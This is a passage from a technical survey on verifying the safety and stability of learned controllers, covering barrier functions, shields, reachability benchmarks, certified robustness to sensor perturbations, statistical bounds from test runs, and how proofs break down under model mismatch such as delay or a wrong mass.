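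A control barrier function supplies both the states and the actions. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define it for continuous time and with the signs reversed, so that B ≥ 0 marks the safe side. For dynamics ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, every state on that side must have at least one available action u with

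∇B(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, where B = 0, this action must stop B from falling. Further inside, B may fall, but only at a limited rate. The condition concerns the actions that are available, whatever the policy would choose. A shield can let the policy's action through if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise substitute one that does.

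*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), by Osbert Bastani, uses a different kind of shield on cart-pole. The learned policy had to drive the cart to the right without letting the pole lean more than 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees). At each step, the shield simulates the policy's chosen action followed by up to 100 steps of a recovery policy, which tries to bring the cart to rest with the pole upright. If the simulation ends in a region where a backup controller provably keeps the pole up, the shield allows the policy's action. If not, the recovery policy takes over, which is safe because the previous check showed that it would succeed from the current state.

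This check follows one trajectory from the current state, so it avoids the growing boxes of reachability analysis. But it has to simulate many steps for every action, and its guarantee fails if the model is wrong, unless a separate monitor detects the error in time. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states. Lv and colleagues consider shields best suited to temporary obstacles, since a machine that passes the same permanent obstacle every day needs an intervention each time.

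### Results from the 2026 competition

The ARCH-COMP competition has a yearly category for machines with neural-network controllers. In the 2026 edition, four reachability tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table shows how long each tool took to prove the required property on some of these benchmarks. A dash means the tool reported no proof.

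| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – | – |
| Navigation, training on sets of states | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
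| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s | – | – | – |

The cart-pole controller had to bring the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity to within 0.001 of zero by 8 seconds and keep them there until 10 seconds. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, was the only tool to prove this, and only after its developers shrank the starting box to 40 percent of its width in each dimension. The proof therefore covers 2.6 percent of the original volume, with the cart starting within 4 centimetres of the centre and the pole within 2.3 degrees of vertical. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this task is hard because the controller acts so often. It makes 50 decisions a second, and the enclosures can grow at each one.

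The number of state variables matters less than one might expect. The competition's quadrotor has twelve, and CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it climbs to an altitude of about one metre within the five seconds allowed. Li and colleagues did not obtain a stability proof for their twelve-variable quadrotor, but the competition's task is much narrower. It lasts only five seconds, and all six angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, while the other six variables start anywhere within ±0.4. Even so, CROWN-Reach had to split this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers reduced the range to ±0.004.

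The training method had a large effect on verification in the navigation task, in which a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA was about 180 times faster on the controller trained with sets of states than on the one trained in the ordinary way, and two tools could verify only the set-trained controller.

Details of the model can reverse a result. On a single-pendulum benchmark, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum enters and stays in the required range when the controller updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. immrax supports only controllers that update continuously, and when the same controller does so, simulation produced a trajectory that misses the range.

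All the networks had at most a thousand neurons, and the set of solved benchmarks hardly changed from 2025.

### When a proof fails

A safety proof can fail even when the policy is safe. For example, the pendulum's seventh box contains bad states, but the pendulum stays well away from them.

CORA usually simulates random runs to look for real violations before it attempts a proof. If a run appears unsafe, CORA confirms the violation with guaranteed bounds, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation inaccurate. Three of the competition's tools disproved the safety of a twelve-variable airplane benchmark this way in 2 to 7 seconds. If a tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the engineer can compute tighter enclosures or change the policy until a proof succeeds.

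ReachECO, which Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, takes the latter course. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. The controllers in their experiments learn by gradient descent, as neural networks do, but run as logic circuits. A repair can therefore change the action in one cell and leave all the others exactly as they were. The method proceeds as follows:

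1. Push boxes forward through the controller and the dynamics, and include the states between control steps. Stop when a box might lead to a bad state, or to a state from which a bad one is already known to be unavoidable.
2. Look for another action in that cell that avoids the problem for every state in the box.
3. If there is none, go back one time step and look for an earlier change, which must now keep the system safe for one step longer.
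4. Give all the required changes to a solver, which chooses one action per cell. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, in which case the method searches further back. Among the solutions that work, the solver looks for one close to the original controller.
5. Resume the verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Kresse and colleagues proved that the method is sound, so any controller it returns as safe is safe under the dynamics model, up to the stated horizon or, if the reachable set stops spreading, forever. They also proved that it always stops if there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. If some choice of actions would pass the verifier's checks, a version that tries every action will find a safe controller unless the solver runs out of time. When ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe controller may still exist, because the enclosures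 may be too loose to prove it safe or the search may not have tried the right actions.

| Benchmark | Controllers verified | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | No collision, for all time | 19 s on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | Safe speed until docked | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car with two obstacles | 1 of 1 | No collision on the way to the goal | 42 s |

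In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. ReachECO took an average of 19 seconds when its only information was that collisions are unsafe and its only alternative action was full braking. It took 2 seconds when given the exact set of states in which a crash is unavoidable. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained the controllers with a method that rewards safe behaviour, but all the retrained controllers still had collisions in simulation.

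The docking proof covers a larger starting region than the competition's, and more than 850 steps instead of 40. But Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers for it, so the competition's neural network remains unverified. One of their three controllers needed no change. Another did not fail in any of 1,000 simulated runs but still needed changes in five cells before the proof succeeded. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of its simulated runs from the starting region, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

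The car had also completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the verifier reported a possible collision at the third time step. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells contained rare but real failures that the simulations had missed, or whether the enclosures were too loose and the original controller was already safe.

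## What can be guaranteed without a model of the system?

The closed-loop proofs in the previous sections all start from equations of motion. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, and for many machines nobody has equations accurate enough for a proof. Some guarantees can instead come from examining the policy alone, or from running it many times and drawing conclusions from the results.

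An example with a changed environment helps show what such guarantees leave out. Suppose the motor of the standard cart-pole wears out and pushes with half a newton instead of ten. If the pole starts at rest with a lean of 0.05 radians, gravity has a larger effect than the motor (0.49 against 0.45 in the equation for α), and the pole falls whichever way the policy pushes. With this weakened motor, no policy can keep the pole from falling in about one in ten of Gymnasium's starting states.

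### The distance to the nearest change of action

Pointwise robustness comes with a radius, the largest ε for which the policy's action stays the same when no variable changes by more than ε. For a decision tree, a program can compute the radius exactly. Each question compares one variable with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box of states, and the calculation goes leaf by leaf:

1. Find the action that the tree takes at the state s.
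2. Skip every leaf that has the same action.
3. For each remaining leaf, work out how far each variable must move to satisfy the conditions on the way to that leaf. The largest of these amounts is the distance to the leaf, because all the variables can move at once.
4. Take the smallest distance.

The two-question cart-pole tree from the first section pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201, and otherwise pushes right. At θ = −0.05 and ω = −0.3, it pushes left. The nearest threshold, on θ, is only 0.036 away, but crossing it leads to the other leaf that pushes left. To reach the leaf that pushes right, θ must rise by 0.036 and ω by 0.099, so the radius is 0.099.

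Bastani and colleagues solved a small linear program for each of the 385 leaves in their 769-node Atari Pong tree. At five random states, the radius ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. The calculation took 36 to 40 seconds per state for the 7,967-node tree they had extracted without VIPER's weights.

For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same game and verified it with Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks. Reluplex can only check whether a given ε is safe, so they ran it four times per state to locate the radius to within 0.1. This took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the states, and at the fifth Reluplex had not finished after an hour. The gap is probably smaller today, because verifiers based on bound propagation consistently outperform exact solvers in the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compiled, which include cart-pole.

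It is hard to say whether a radius of 0.5 is large, because the same number applies to the ball's position and velocity and to the paddle's acceleration and jerk, and Bastani and colleagues do not give units. If positions are in pixels, an error of one pixel could change the action. A separate program extracts the tree's input state from the screen image, and the radius does not measure how large that program's errors are.

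Five states also give little information about the rest of the state space. Other methods search for whole regions where a policy takes an unwanted action. Marzari and colleagues report that, for a cart-pole network, the PREMAP method found 75.5 percent of the region in 32 seconds without wrongly including any states. A statistical method found 76.8 percent in 4.5 seconds, with an error of 0.3 percent.

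### Why unchanged actions are not enough

Pointwise robustness can protect a whole run if only the sensor readings are wrong. When the error in a reading is below the robustness radius at that state, the policy takes the same action as it would with a correct reading, so a deterministic system moves to the same next state. If this holds at every state in the run, the run is identical to the one without errors, and is safe if the run without errors is safe.

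Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this argument fails if even one state on the run has too small a radius. Such states are hard to avoid on cart-pole, because a balancing policy keeps switching between left and right and so spends its time near the boundary. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) had each cart-pole network play 10,000 games and recorded the smallest gap between the estimated values of the two actions. For every network trained by the two standard methods, that gap was zero, which means the two actions were tied at some state and the slightest error could change which one the policy chose.

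Errors in the state itself are worse. Suppose two cart-poles get the same pushes, but one pole starts 0.01 radians further to the right. Near the vertical, the equations of motion multiply that difference by about 23 in one second, so the poles end up 13 degrees apart. If the first is upright, the second has already passed the 12-degree limit. The policy may have been robust to an error of 0.01 at every state the first pole visited, but the same pushes make the second pole fall. Once the two are further apart than the radius, the guarantee no longer determines which action the policy will take.

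The worn motor doesn't change any radius, because the calculation never involved the motor. The certificate is still true, but we can no longer use it to conclude anything about the run. The argument for a whole run assumed that each action leads to the same next state as before, and the worn motor changes that next state.

### A guaranteed minimum for the reward

Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward rather than each action, so an attack may change some actions as long as that total stays high. In Pong, for instance, a wrong move matters much less while the ball is moving away from the paddle.

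Policy smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it. An attacker may also add errors to the readings, choosing each one after seeing everything so far. The only limit is that the squares of all the errors over the whole run must add up to at most B², where B is the attacker's budget.

To see why noise helps, take a single reading and suppose that the run succeeds with probability p when nobody interferes. The attacker shifts the reading by B. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the attack does the most damage if success depends on one thing only, namely whether the noise in the direction of the shift stays below some cutoff. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the run to succeed with probability p, the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(p). The shift uses up B of that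 distance, so under attack the run still succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

If p is 0.99, the guarantee is 0.91 for a budget of σ, 0.63 for 2σ and 0.25 for 3σ. The formula does not depend on the policy or the system, so the bound applies to any policy and any system.

With many readings, the attacker can react to earlier noise, so the simple argument no longer works. The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues shows that the same formula still holds. Even in the worst case, an adaptive attacker does no more damage than one who uses the entire budget to change a single number in the first reading.

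The probability p has to come from test runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 per policy, and their certificates hold with 95 percent confidence. On cart-pole, which pays one point per step for 200 steps, they bounded the probability of earning each point separately and added up the results. Even a policy that never dropped the pole in 10,000 noisy runs could not get a better certificate than this:

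| Attacker's budget | Highest certifiable average reward |
|---|---|
| σ | 197 |
| 2σ | 175 |
| 3σ | 112 |
| 4σ | 39 |
| 5σ | 6 |

Part of this decline comes from having no model. Starting from rest, the pole takes at least nine steps to fall, even under the worst pushes, but a certificate that doesn't use the dynamics has to allow for a loss at step one.

More noise increases the certified budget but makes the task harder. The smallest σ that Wang and colleagues used on cart-pole was 0.2, which for the pole's angle is 11.5 degrees, almost the tilt at which a run fails.

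### How much attack the certificates cover

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed policies on cart-pole and a one-round version of Pong. The average reward they could guarantee against every attacker was higher than the reward unprotected policies earned under one actual attack, so the guarantees are informative for those two tasks. The smoothed policies earned more under attack than the guaranteed reward, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantees were too pessimistic or the attack was too weak.

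Wang and colleagues improved the training with CAMP, which widens the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions so that noise changes the choice less often. The largest gain came on a version of cart-pole where the policy sees the last five readings. There, with σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.4 evenly over 200 steps can shift each reading by 0.028, or 1.6 degrees if the whole shift goes into the angle.

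In Pong, the certificates cover only tiny attacks. The policy sees images of 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, and CAMP's advantage was clearest for attack budgets between 11.25 and 63.75. Each budget covers a whole round of about 100 frames. Even with a budget of 63.75, an attacker who used all of it on one frame could change every pixel by only three quarters of a brightness level, or a single pixel by 64 levels.

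The certificate of Kumar and colleagues gives no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The bound allows for one early error ruining all later rewards, whereas in Pong each round is almost independent of the earlier ones. To disturb each of 21 rounds as badly as one, an attacker needs about 4.6 times the budget (√21). Guaranteeing performance against that budget would take 4.6 times the noise, which the policy cannot tolerate.

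*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends the certificates to other kinds of budget, including one that limits how many of the policy's actions an attacker can replace. It also reports tighter bounds for the original budget. With unlimited test runs, no method that uses only the total rewards could improve on the formula above, because in some games an attacker achieves it exactly. The tighter bounds must therefore come from making better use of a finite sample.

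All these certificates concern the average reward, so a policy with a certified average of 175 may still drop the pole early in some runs. They also assume that the system behaves as it did in the test runs. With the worn motor, no policy could average 190 points out of 200, because the pole cannot be balanced from a tenth of the starting states. A certificate of 197 would then be wrong even if nobody had tampered with the readings, because the attacker's budget covers errors in what the policy observes, not changes in the motor.

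### What fifty perfect runs show

Bastani and colleagues tested their Pong networks in 50 games each, and the networks scored perfectly. Without any model, this gives a bound on how often they fail. If a policy fails in a fraction q of all runs, it gets through n independent runs without failing with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For 50 runs, this probability drops below 5 percent once

q > 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

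After 50 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still just under 6 percent. For a larger number n of runs without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | below 5.8% |
| 100 | below 3.0% |
| 1,000 | below 0.30% |
| 10,000 | below 0.030% |
| 3 million | below 0.0001% |

A single failure in 50 runs raises the limit from 5.8 to 9.1 percent.

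This is why the toy Pong tree could have a losing start despite its perfect test record. The bound also covers only runs as long as the tested ones (250 steps in toy Pong), whereas Z3's proof covers runs of any length.

The calculation is valid only if nobody used the same runs to choose the policy. Suppose researchers test 20 policies, each of which fails in 6 percent of runs. There is a 60 percent chance that at least one completes 50 runs without failing, and if the researchers report only that one, its record looks like evidence of a lower failure rate. For Atari Pong, VIPER produced 80 trees and returned the one that performed best, so a valid bound for that tree needs new runs after the choice.

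The test runs must also come from the same distribution as the runs in actual use. Opponents can deliberately break this assumption, as the adversaries did when they steered KataGo into positions that hardly ever occur in normal play. The worn motor also breaks it. After 10,000 perfect runs with the original motor, the table limits the failure rate to 0.03 percent, but at least 10 percent of runs fail with the worn one. More tests with the original motor would lower the limit, but it still wouldn't apply to the worn motor.

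### Stability from a finite number of runs

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem meant to establish stability from a finite number of runs, which is surprising because stability concerns what happens as time goes to infinity. The paper also presents a training method called L-REINFORCE. The intended guarantee is mean-square stability, which means that from every starting state within some distance of the goal, the average squared distance to the goal approaches zero.

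Their approach uses a function L that behaves like a Lyapunov function, but L only has to fall on average over the states that the system visits. Let c(s) be the squared distance from the goal, cut off at a maximum c̄, and suppose L(s) is never more than α₂c(s). From M runs of T steps each, one computes the average of

L(sₜ₊₁) − L(sₜ) + α₃c(sₜ),

where α₃ is a small positive constant. If this average is at most −ε and the runs are long enough, the theorem states that the system is stable with a probability of at least

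1 − exp(−2M [(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1)) / b₂]²),

with b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄. "Long enough" means that T is at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)).

The theorem makes three assumptions about the system. Under the policy, the distribution of states must settle into a single long-run distribution. Runs must be able to start anywhere close to the goal. The distribution must also settle fast enough, at a rate given by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A finite number of runs cannot determine γ, so a method that was supposed to need no model still needs an assumption about the dynamics.

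A more serious problem is that the theorem's two conditions on the data can never both hold. The changes in L along a run add up to its last value minus its first. L is never negative and never exceeds α₂c̄, so it can fall by at most α₂c̄, and the term with α₃ only makes the average larger. An average of −ε or less is therefore possible only if T is at most α₂c̄/ε. But the theorem requires T to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), which is larger because b₁ is larger than α₂c̄ and the exponent is greater than 1. (If b₁ is smaller than ε, even a single step exceeds the limit of α₂c̄/ε.) The proof of Lyapunov's theorem uses the same reasoning.

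So the theorem never applies to any data, whatever the system. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the changes in L average out to zero over the long run, which leaves α₃ times the average of c. Stability then requires the average of c to be exactly zero, and no finite sample can distinguish zero from a very small positive number.

Han and colleagues tested L-REINFORCE on a simulated cart-pole with pushes of −10, 0 or 10 newtons. The cart started up to a metre from the middle, and each policy update used 20 runs of up to 250 steps. In the simulations they show, the trained policy brought the cart to the middle and kept the pole up, while ordinary REINFORCE, the older algorithm on which theirs builds, left the cart out of position and the pole swinging. But with their settings, the guarantee requires runs of at least 150,000 steps. Even with 20 infinitely long runs, the formula gives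 a probability of less than one in a billion.

No policy could be mean-square stable on this task. As on the standard task, pushes of a fixed 10 newtons prevent convergence. The extra option of not pushing hardly helps, because a pole without pushes tips over unless it is perfectly balanced, which almost never happens. The simulations show the system staying near the goal, and test runs can support a claim of that kind. If 20 new runs all stay within a chosen distance of the goal for 250 steps, then at 95 percent confidence, fewer than 14 percent of such runs go beyond that distance within 250 steps.

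Even if the theorem's conditions could hold, its guarantee would not extend to the system with the worn motor. Han and colleagues note that the assumption of a long-run distribution applies to a policy and a system together. With a different motor, the same policy has a different long-run distribution, or none if the pole falls, and the recorded runs describe only the old distribution.

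## What happens to a proof when the real system differs from the model?

The worn motor from the previous section is also a problem for guarantees that do rest on equations of motion. A closed-loop proof has the form "if the state changes according to f, then the policy has property P". If the real machine doesn't follow f, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the machine. The policy may work anyway, but finding out how wrong the model can be before the policy fails takes a separate argument.

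### How models go wrong

The simplest error is a wrong parameter. The equations have the right form, but the mass was measured badly or the friction has changed since. Small differences can matter, as in toy Pong, where a difference of half a unit in paddle length on each side determined whether Z3 found a losing starting position or a proof.

A model can also leave out forces. The cart-pole equations that Wu and colleagues used have no terms for friction, a draught or a sloping track.

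Delay is a less obvious mismatch between the model and the real system. In the equations, the action depends on the present state, but sensors, computers and motors all take time. If a controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, holding the action between updates adds up to 0.05 seconds of delay.

Sometimes the model has too few state variables. A real motor takes time to build up torque, and a long pole can bend and vibrate, so the current torque and the pole's bending are also part of the state. Engineers call these omitted effects unmodelled dynamics. A Lyapunov function of θ and ω cannot account for them, because two machines with the same θ and ω may move differently. Delay causes the same problem, because commands that have not yet reached the motor also affect what happens next.

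Researchers introduce other errors on purpose to make a proof easier. Bastani and colleagues replaced the cart-pole equations with polynomials. Wu and colleagues calculated each next state as if every variable kept its current rate of change for 0.05 seconds. Under that rule, a frictionless half-metre pendulum making small swings about its lowest point gains about 5 percent in energy per step, when its energy should stay constant. In both cases the original and simplified equations are known, so researchers can calculate a limit on the difference between them.

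### How much error a Lyapunov proof tolerates

A Lyapunov proof has some slack, because V usually falls faster than it needs to. The inverted pendulum from the hand proof shows how to measure the slack. Suppose an unknown influence adds an acceleration d:

dω/dt = 19.62 sin θ − 32θ − 5.333ω + d.

We know only that |d| ≤ D, and d may change with time and with the state. The controller and V stay the same, and r = √(θ² + ω²) is the distance from the goal.

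1. Without d, the rate of change of V was at most −4.333ω² − 12.38θ², which is at most −4.333r².
2. The new acceleration changes V only through ω. It adds (∂V/∂ω) · d, which is (ω + θ)d.
3. The sum ω + θ is at most √2 · r in size, so the added term is at most 1.414rD.

Therefore

dV/dt ≤ −4.333r² + 1.414rD,

which is negative wherever r is greater than about 0.33D.

V keeps decreasing until the pendulum's state is within 0.33D of the goal. The state can leave this disc again, but it stays inside the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the disc. For D = 1 radian per second squared, that limits the tilt to about 19 degrees. A constant push of this size tilts the pendulum by only 4.6 degrees, so the bound is quite loose.

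A torque limit restricts how large D can be before this argument fails. With a limit of 0.75 newton-metres, the certified region was the set where V is below 3.4, and the nearest point on its edge is 0.61 from the goal. V falls everywhere on the edge if D is below about 1.8, which corresponds to 9 percent of the motor's maximum torque. If D is larger, the argument no longer proves that the pendulum stays in the region.

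Discrete-time proofs have the same kind of slack. Wu and colleagues prove that V falls by at least ζ per step outside the excluded zone around the goal. If V changes by at most L times the distance between two states, V still falls whenever the true next state lies in the checked box and is less than ζ/L from the predicted one.

These calculations do not supply the value of D. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a way to train Lyapunov functions that tolerate disturbances, acknowledges this. Its guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on the model error, so if the bound holds only with high probability, the guarantee does too. A bound taken from measurements also has the same weakness as test runs, because the error may be larger in a state where nobody measured it.

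The amount of model error that can be tolerated varies a lot between systems. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) deliberately degraded the nominal model used by a method that certifies planned movements. The method's recall (roughly, the share of good plans that it certifies) stayed above one half until the degradation reached 16.6 percent for a point mass and 1.4 percent for a bicycle model. The drop in recall measures lost certificates, not crashes, but a planner that can certify hardly anything is of little use.

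### Errors that vanish at the goal

With a fixed D, the proof guarantees only that the pendulum gets near the goal. If the error persists at the goal, no stronger guarantee is possible. A steady draught, for example, makes the pendulum rest at a slight tilt, and sensor bias has a similar effect.

A wrong mass is different. When the pendulum is upright and still, neither gravity nor the controller exerts any torque on it, whatever it weighs, so the error there is zero. Suppose the error is at most kr, so that it shrinks in proportion to the distance from the goal. The inequality then becomes

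dV/dt ≤ −(4.333 − 1.414k)r²,

and the pendulum still converges to the goal if k is less than about 3.06.

The system stays stable near the goal if the model error shrinks faster than r, as the Taylor error does in the 2018 stability proof for cart-pole, but the certified region may be smaller.

*Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) applies this idea to a learned model in which a neural network translates the robot's state into a longer list of features whose motion is approximately linear. An engineer then designs an LQR controller for the linear model. A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which the stability certificate also holds for the robot. These conditions mainly concern the model's one-step error, whose first derivatives must be zero at the target.

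A model can predict the robot's physical state one step ahead perfectly and still produce a misleading certificate, because training penalises errors in that state but the LQR controller also uses the additional features.

### A heavier pendulum

Suppose the pendulum's true mass is m instead of 0.15 kg, and the controller is still u = −1.2θ − 0.1ω. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the pendulum over with a torque of mglθ = 4.905mθ, and the controller pushes back with 1.2θ. The controller is stronger only if

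m < 1.2 / 4.905 ≈ 0.245 kg.

Above that mass, the upright position is unstable. Friction slows the fall but cannot prevent it. A pendulum of 0.26 kg, for example, comes to rest leaning at 34 degrees, where the two torques balance.

The original proof gives out well before 0.245 kg. The mass error adds an acceleration of

d = (1 − 0.15/m)(32θ + 5.333ω),

so k is 32.4(1 − 0.15/m), and the condition k < 3.06 covers masses only up to about 0.166 kg. That condition treats the error as if it always pointed in the worst direction. If we put the exact formula for d into dV/dt instead, the same V works up to about 0.192 kg. Between 0.192 and 0.245 kg, V sometimes rises, yet the pendulum is stable, and a new Lyapunov function calculated with the true mass would prove it. A certificate that fails on the real system is therefore no evidence that the policy fails too.

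### A late torque

Now let the mass be correct but the torque arrive τ seconds late. For small tilts,

dω/dt = 19.62θ − 2.667ω − 32θ(t − τ) − 2.667ω(t − τ).

The damping of 5.333ω has split into two equal parts because friction acts at once, while the controller's share is late.

For a short delay τ, θ(t − τ) is roughly θ − τω, so the term −32θ(t − τ) contributes +32τω. This works against the damping and, by this estimate, cancels it when τ = 5.333/32 ≈ 0.167 seconds. This happens because, as the pendulum swings back towards upright, the motor is still responding to the larger tilt of a moment ago and pushes too hard.

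For the exact limit, consider the borderline case in which the pendulum swings forever with constant amplitude. Write the swing as θ = e^(iνt), where ν is its frequency and i the square root of −1. A delay of τ multiplies a signal of this form by e^(−iντ), so the equation becomes

ν² + 19.62 − 2.667iν = (32 + 2.667iν) · e^(−iντ).

1. The factor e^(−iντ) has size 1, so the other two expressions must be equal in size. Their imaginary parts already are, which leaves ν² + 19.62 = 32 and gives ν = 3.52 radians per second.
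2. The two expressions then differ only in the sign of their imaginary part. Their angles are −φ and φ, with tan φ = 2.667ν/32 = 0.293, so φ = 0.285.
3. The delay has to turn one into the other, so ντ = 2φ = 0.570 and τ ≈ 0.162 seconds.

If the torque is later than that, small oscillations grow.

Limits like this one apply only to small motions. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations of Optimality Principles* (2019) reports a delay limit of 63.8 milliseconds for a neural-network controller, but cautions that this figure mostly concerns hovering. In simulated fast flights with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds, the controller became less stable as the delay grew. At 36 milliseconds, little more than half the calculated limit, it could neither follow its trajectory nor hover at the end.

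### Controllers that estimate the state

Engineers call such limits stability margins. The gain margin describes how far the actuator's output can differ from the command before the closed loop becomes unstable. With the correct mass and no delay, the pendulum needs at least 61 percent of the commanded torque (19.62/32) and has no upper limit. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) extends the disk margin, a more general measure, to neural-network controllers of linear systems. The disk margin covers unmodelled dynamics between the controller's output and the machine.

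An LQR controller that receives the exact state has large stability margins. The loop remains stable when the actuator delivers anything from half the commanded force upwards. But many machines can't measure their whole state. The classical solution is to give the controller an estimate from a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with the dynamics model. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, this combination of filter and controller is optimal. Engineers wanted to know whether it also had guaranteed margins.

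In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle showed that it has none. His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller receives only y = x₁ + v. The terms w and v are random noise with intensities σ and 1, respectively. The controller is designed to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q gives accuracy more weight relative to effort.

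The optimal controller multiplies each estimated state variable by −f, with f = 2 + √(4 + q), and adds the results to get u. The filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose the actuator delivers m times the commanded force, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The closed loop has four variables, two true and two estimated. Its stability depends on the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial, whose last two coefficients are

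d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 − (m − 1)df.

Stability requires both to be positive. The second is positive only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

All the controllers in this family are stable and optimal on the model, but 6.25 percent (1/16) too much force destabilises every one of them, because f and d are always greater than 4. With q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only if the actuator delivers between 92.1 and 105.6 percent of the commanded force. With q = σ = 1,000,000, an excess of one part in a million makes it unstable.

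Some designs with an estimator are less fragile. If the designer tunes the filter as though strong noise entered only through the same input as u, the margins in this example approach those of LQR with the exact state, but the filter is no longer optimal for the original noise. Doyle concluded that designers have to check each controller's margins individually.

The same caution applies to learned controllers that estimate the system's state, such as the quadrotor policy with a distance sensor that Shi and colleagues verified. Doyle's numbers don't apply to that policy, but its stability proof doesn't imply any particular margin.

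### Controllers that adapt

If a system's parameters are uncertain, an adaptive controller can adjust its own gains while it runs. By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for classes of linear systems with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between input and output, but unmodelled dynamics usually increase this number.

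Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much depends on this assumption. Their controller was designed for the system dy/dt = −y + 2u and used

u = kᵣr + kᵧy,

where r is the reference signal that the output y should follow. The controller changed each gain in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by the signal that the gain applies to. The ideal gains were kᵧ = −1 and kᵣ = 1.5. In the simulated plant, however, the input first passed through a fast, well-damped component that the model left out, which delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds.

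With fixed gains, the omission would have been harmless. In the model, any negative kᵧ gives a stable loop. With the extra component, the stability of the loop depends on the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458kᵧ,

and a standard test shows that the loop is stable if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 − 458kᵧ, which means that kᵧ must stay above about −17. The ideal value of −1 is nowhere near that limit.

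Adaptation can push kᵧ past the stability limit. Rohrs and colleagues held the reference at 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t to the output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but kᵧ kept drifting until the system became unstable. With constant references, they saw this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. In another run, a constant disturbance also led to instability. Weaker disturbances only delayed the instability, and the delay was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output.

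The gains drift for two reasons. First, when the reference is constant, the output matches it for every pair of gains on the line 2kᵣ = 1 − 2kᵧ, so the tracking error cannot determine where on the line the gains should be. Second, the disturbance appears in both the output and the tracking error, so their product contains the square of the disturbance, which does not average to zero and keeps pushing kᵧ in the same direction.

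The reference signal can also cause instability. The system failed with a reference of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, but not with 0.3 + 2 sin 8t. At 16.1 radians per second, the loop lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error it should reduce.

In a 1983 version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless somebody solved these problems. In the 1985 article, they were milder and accepted using the algorithms with a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

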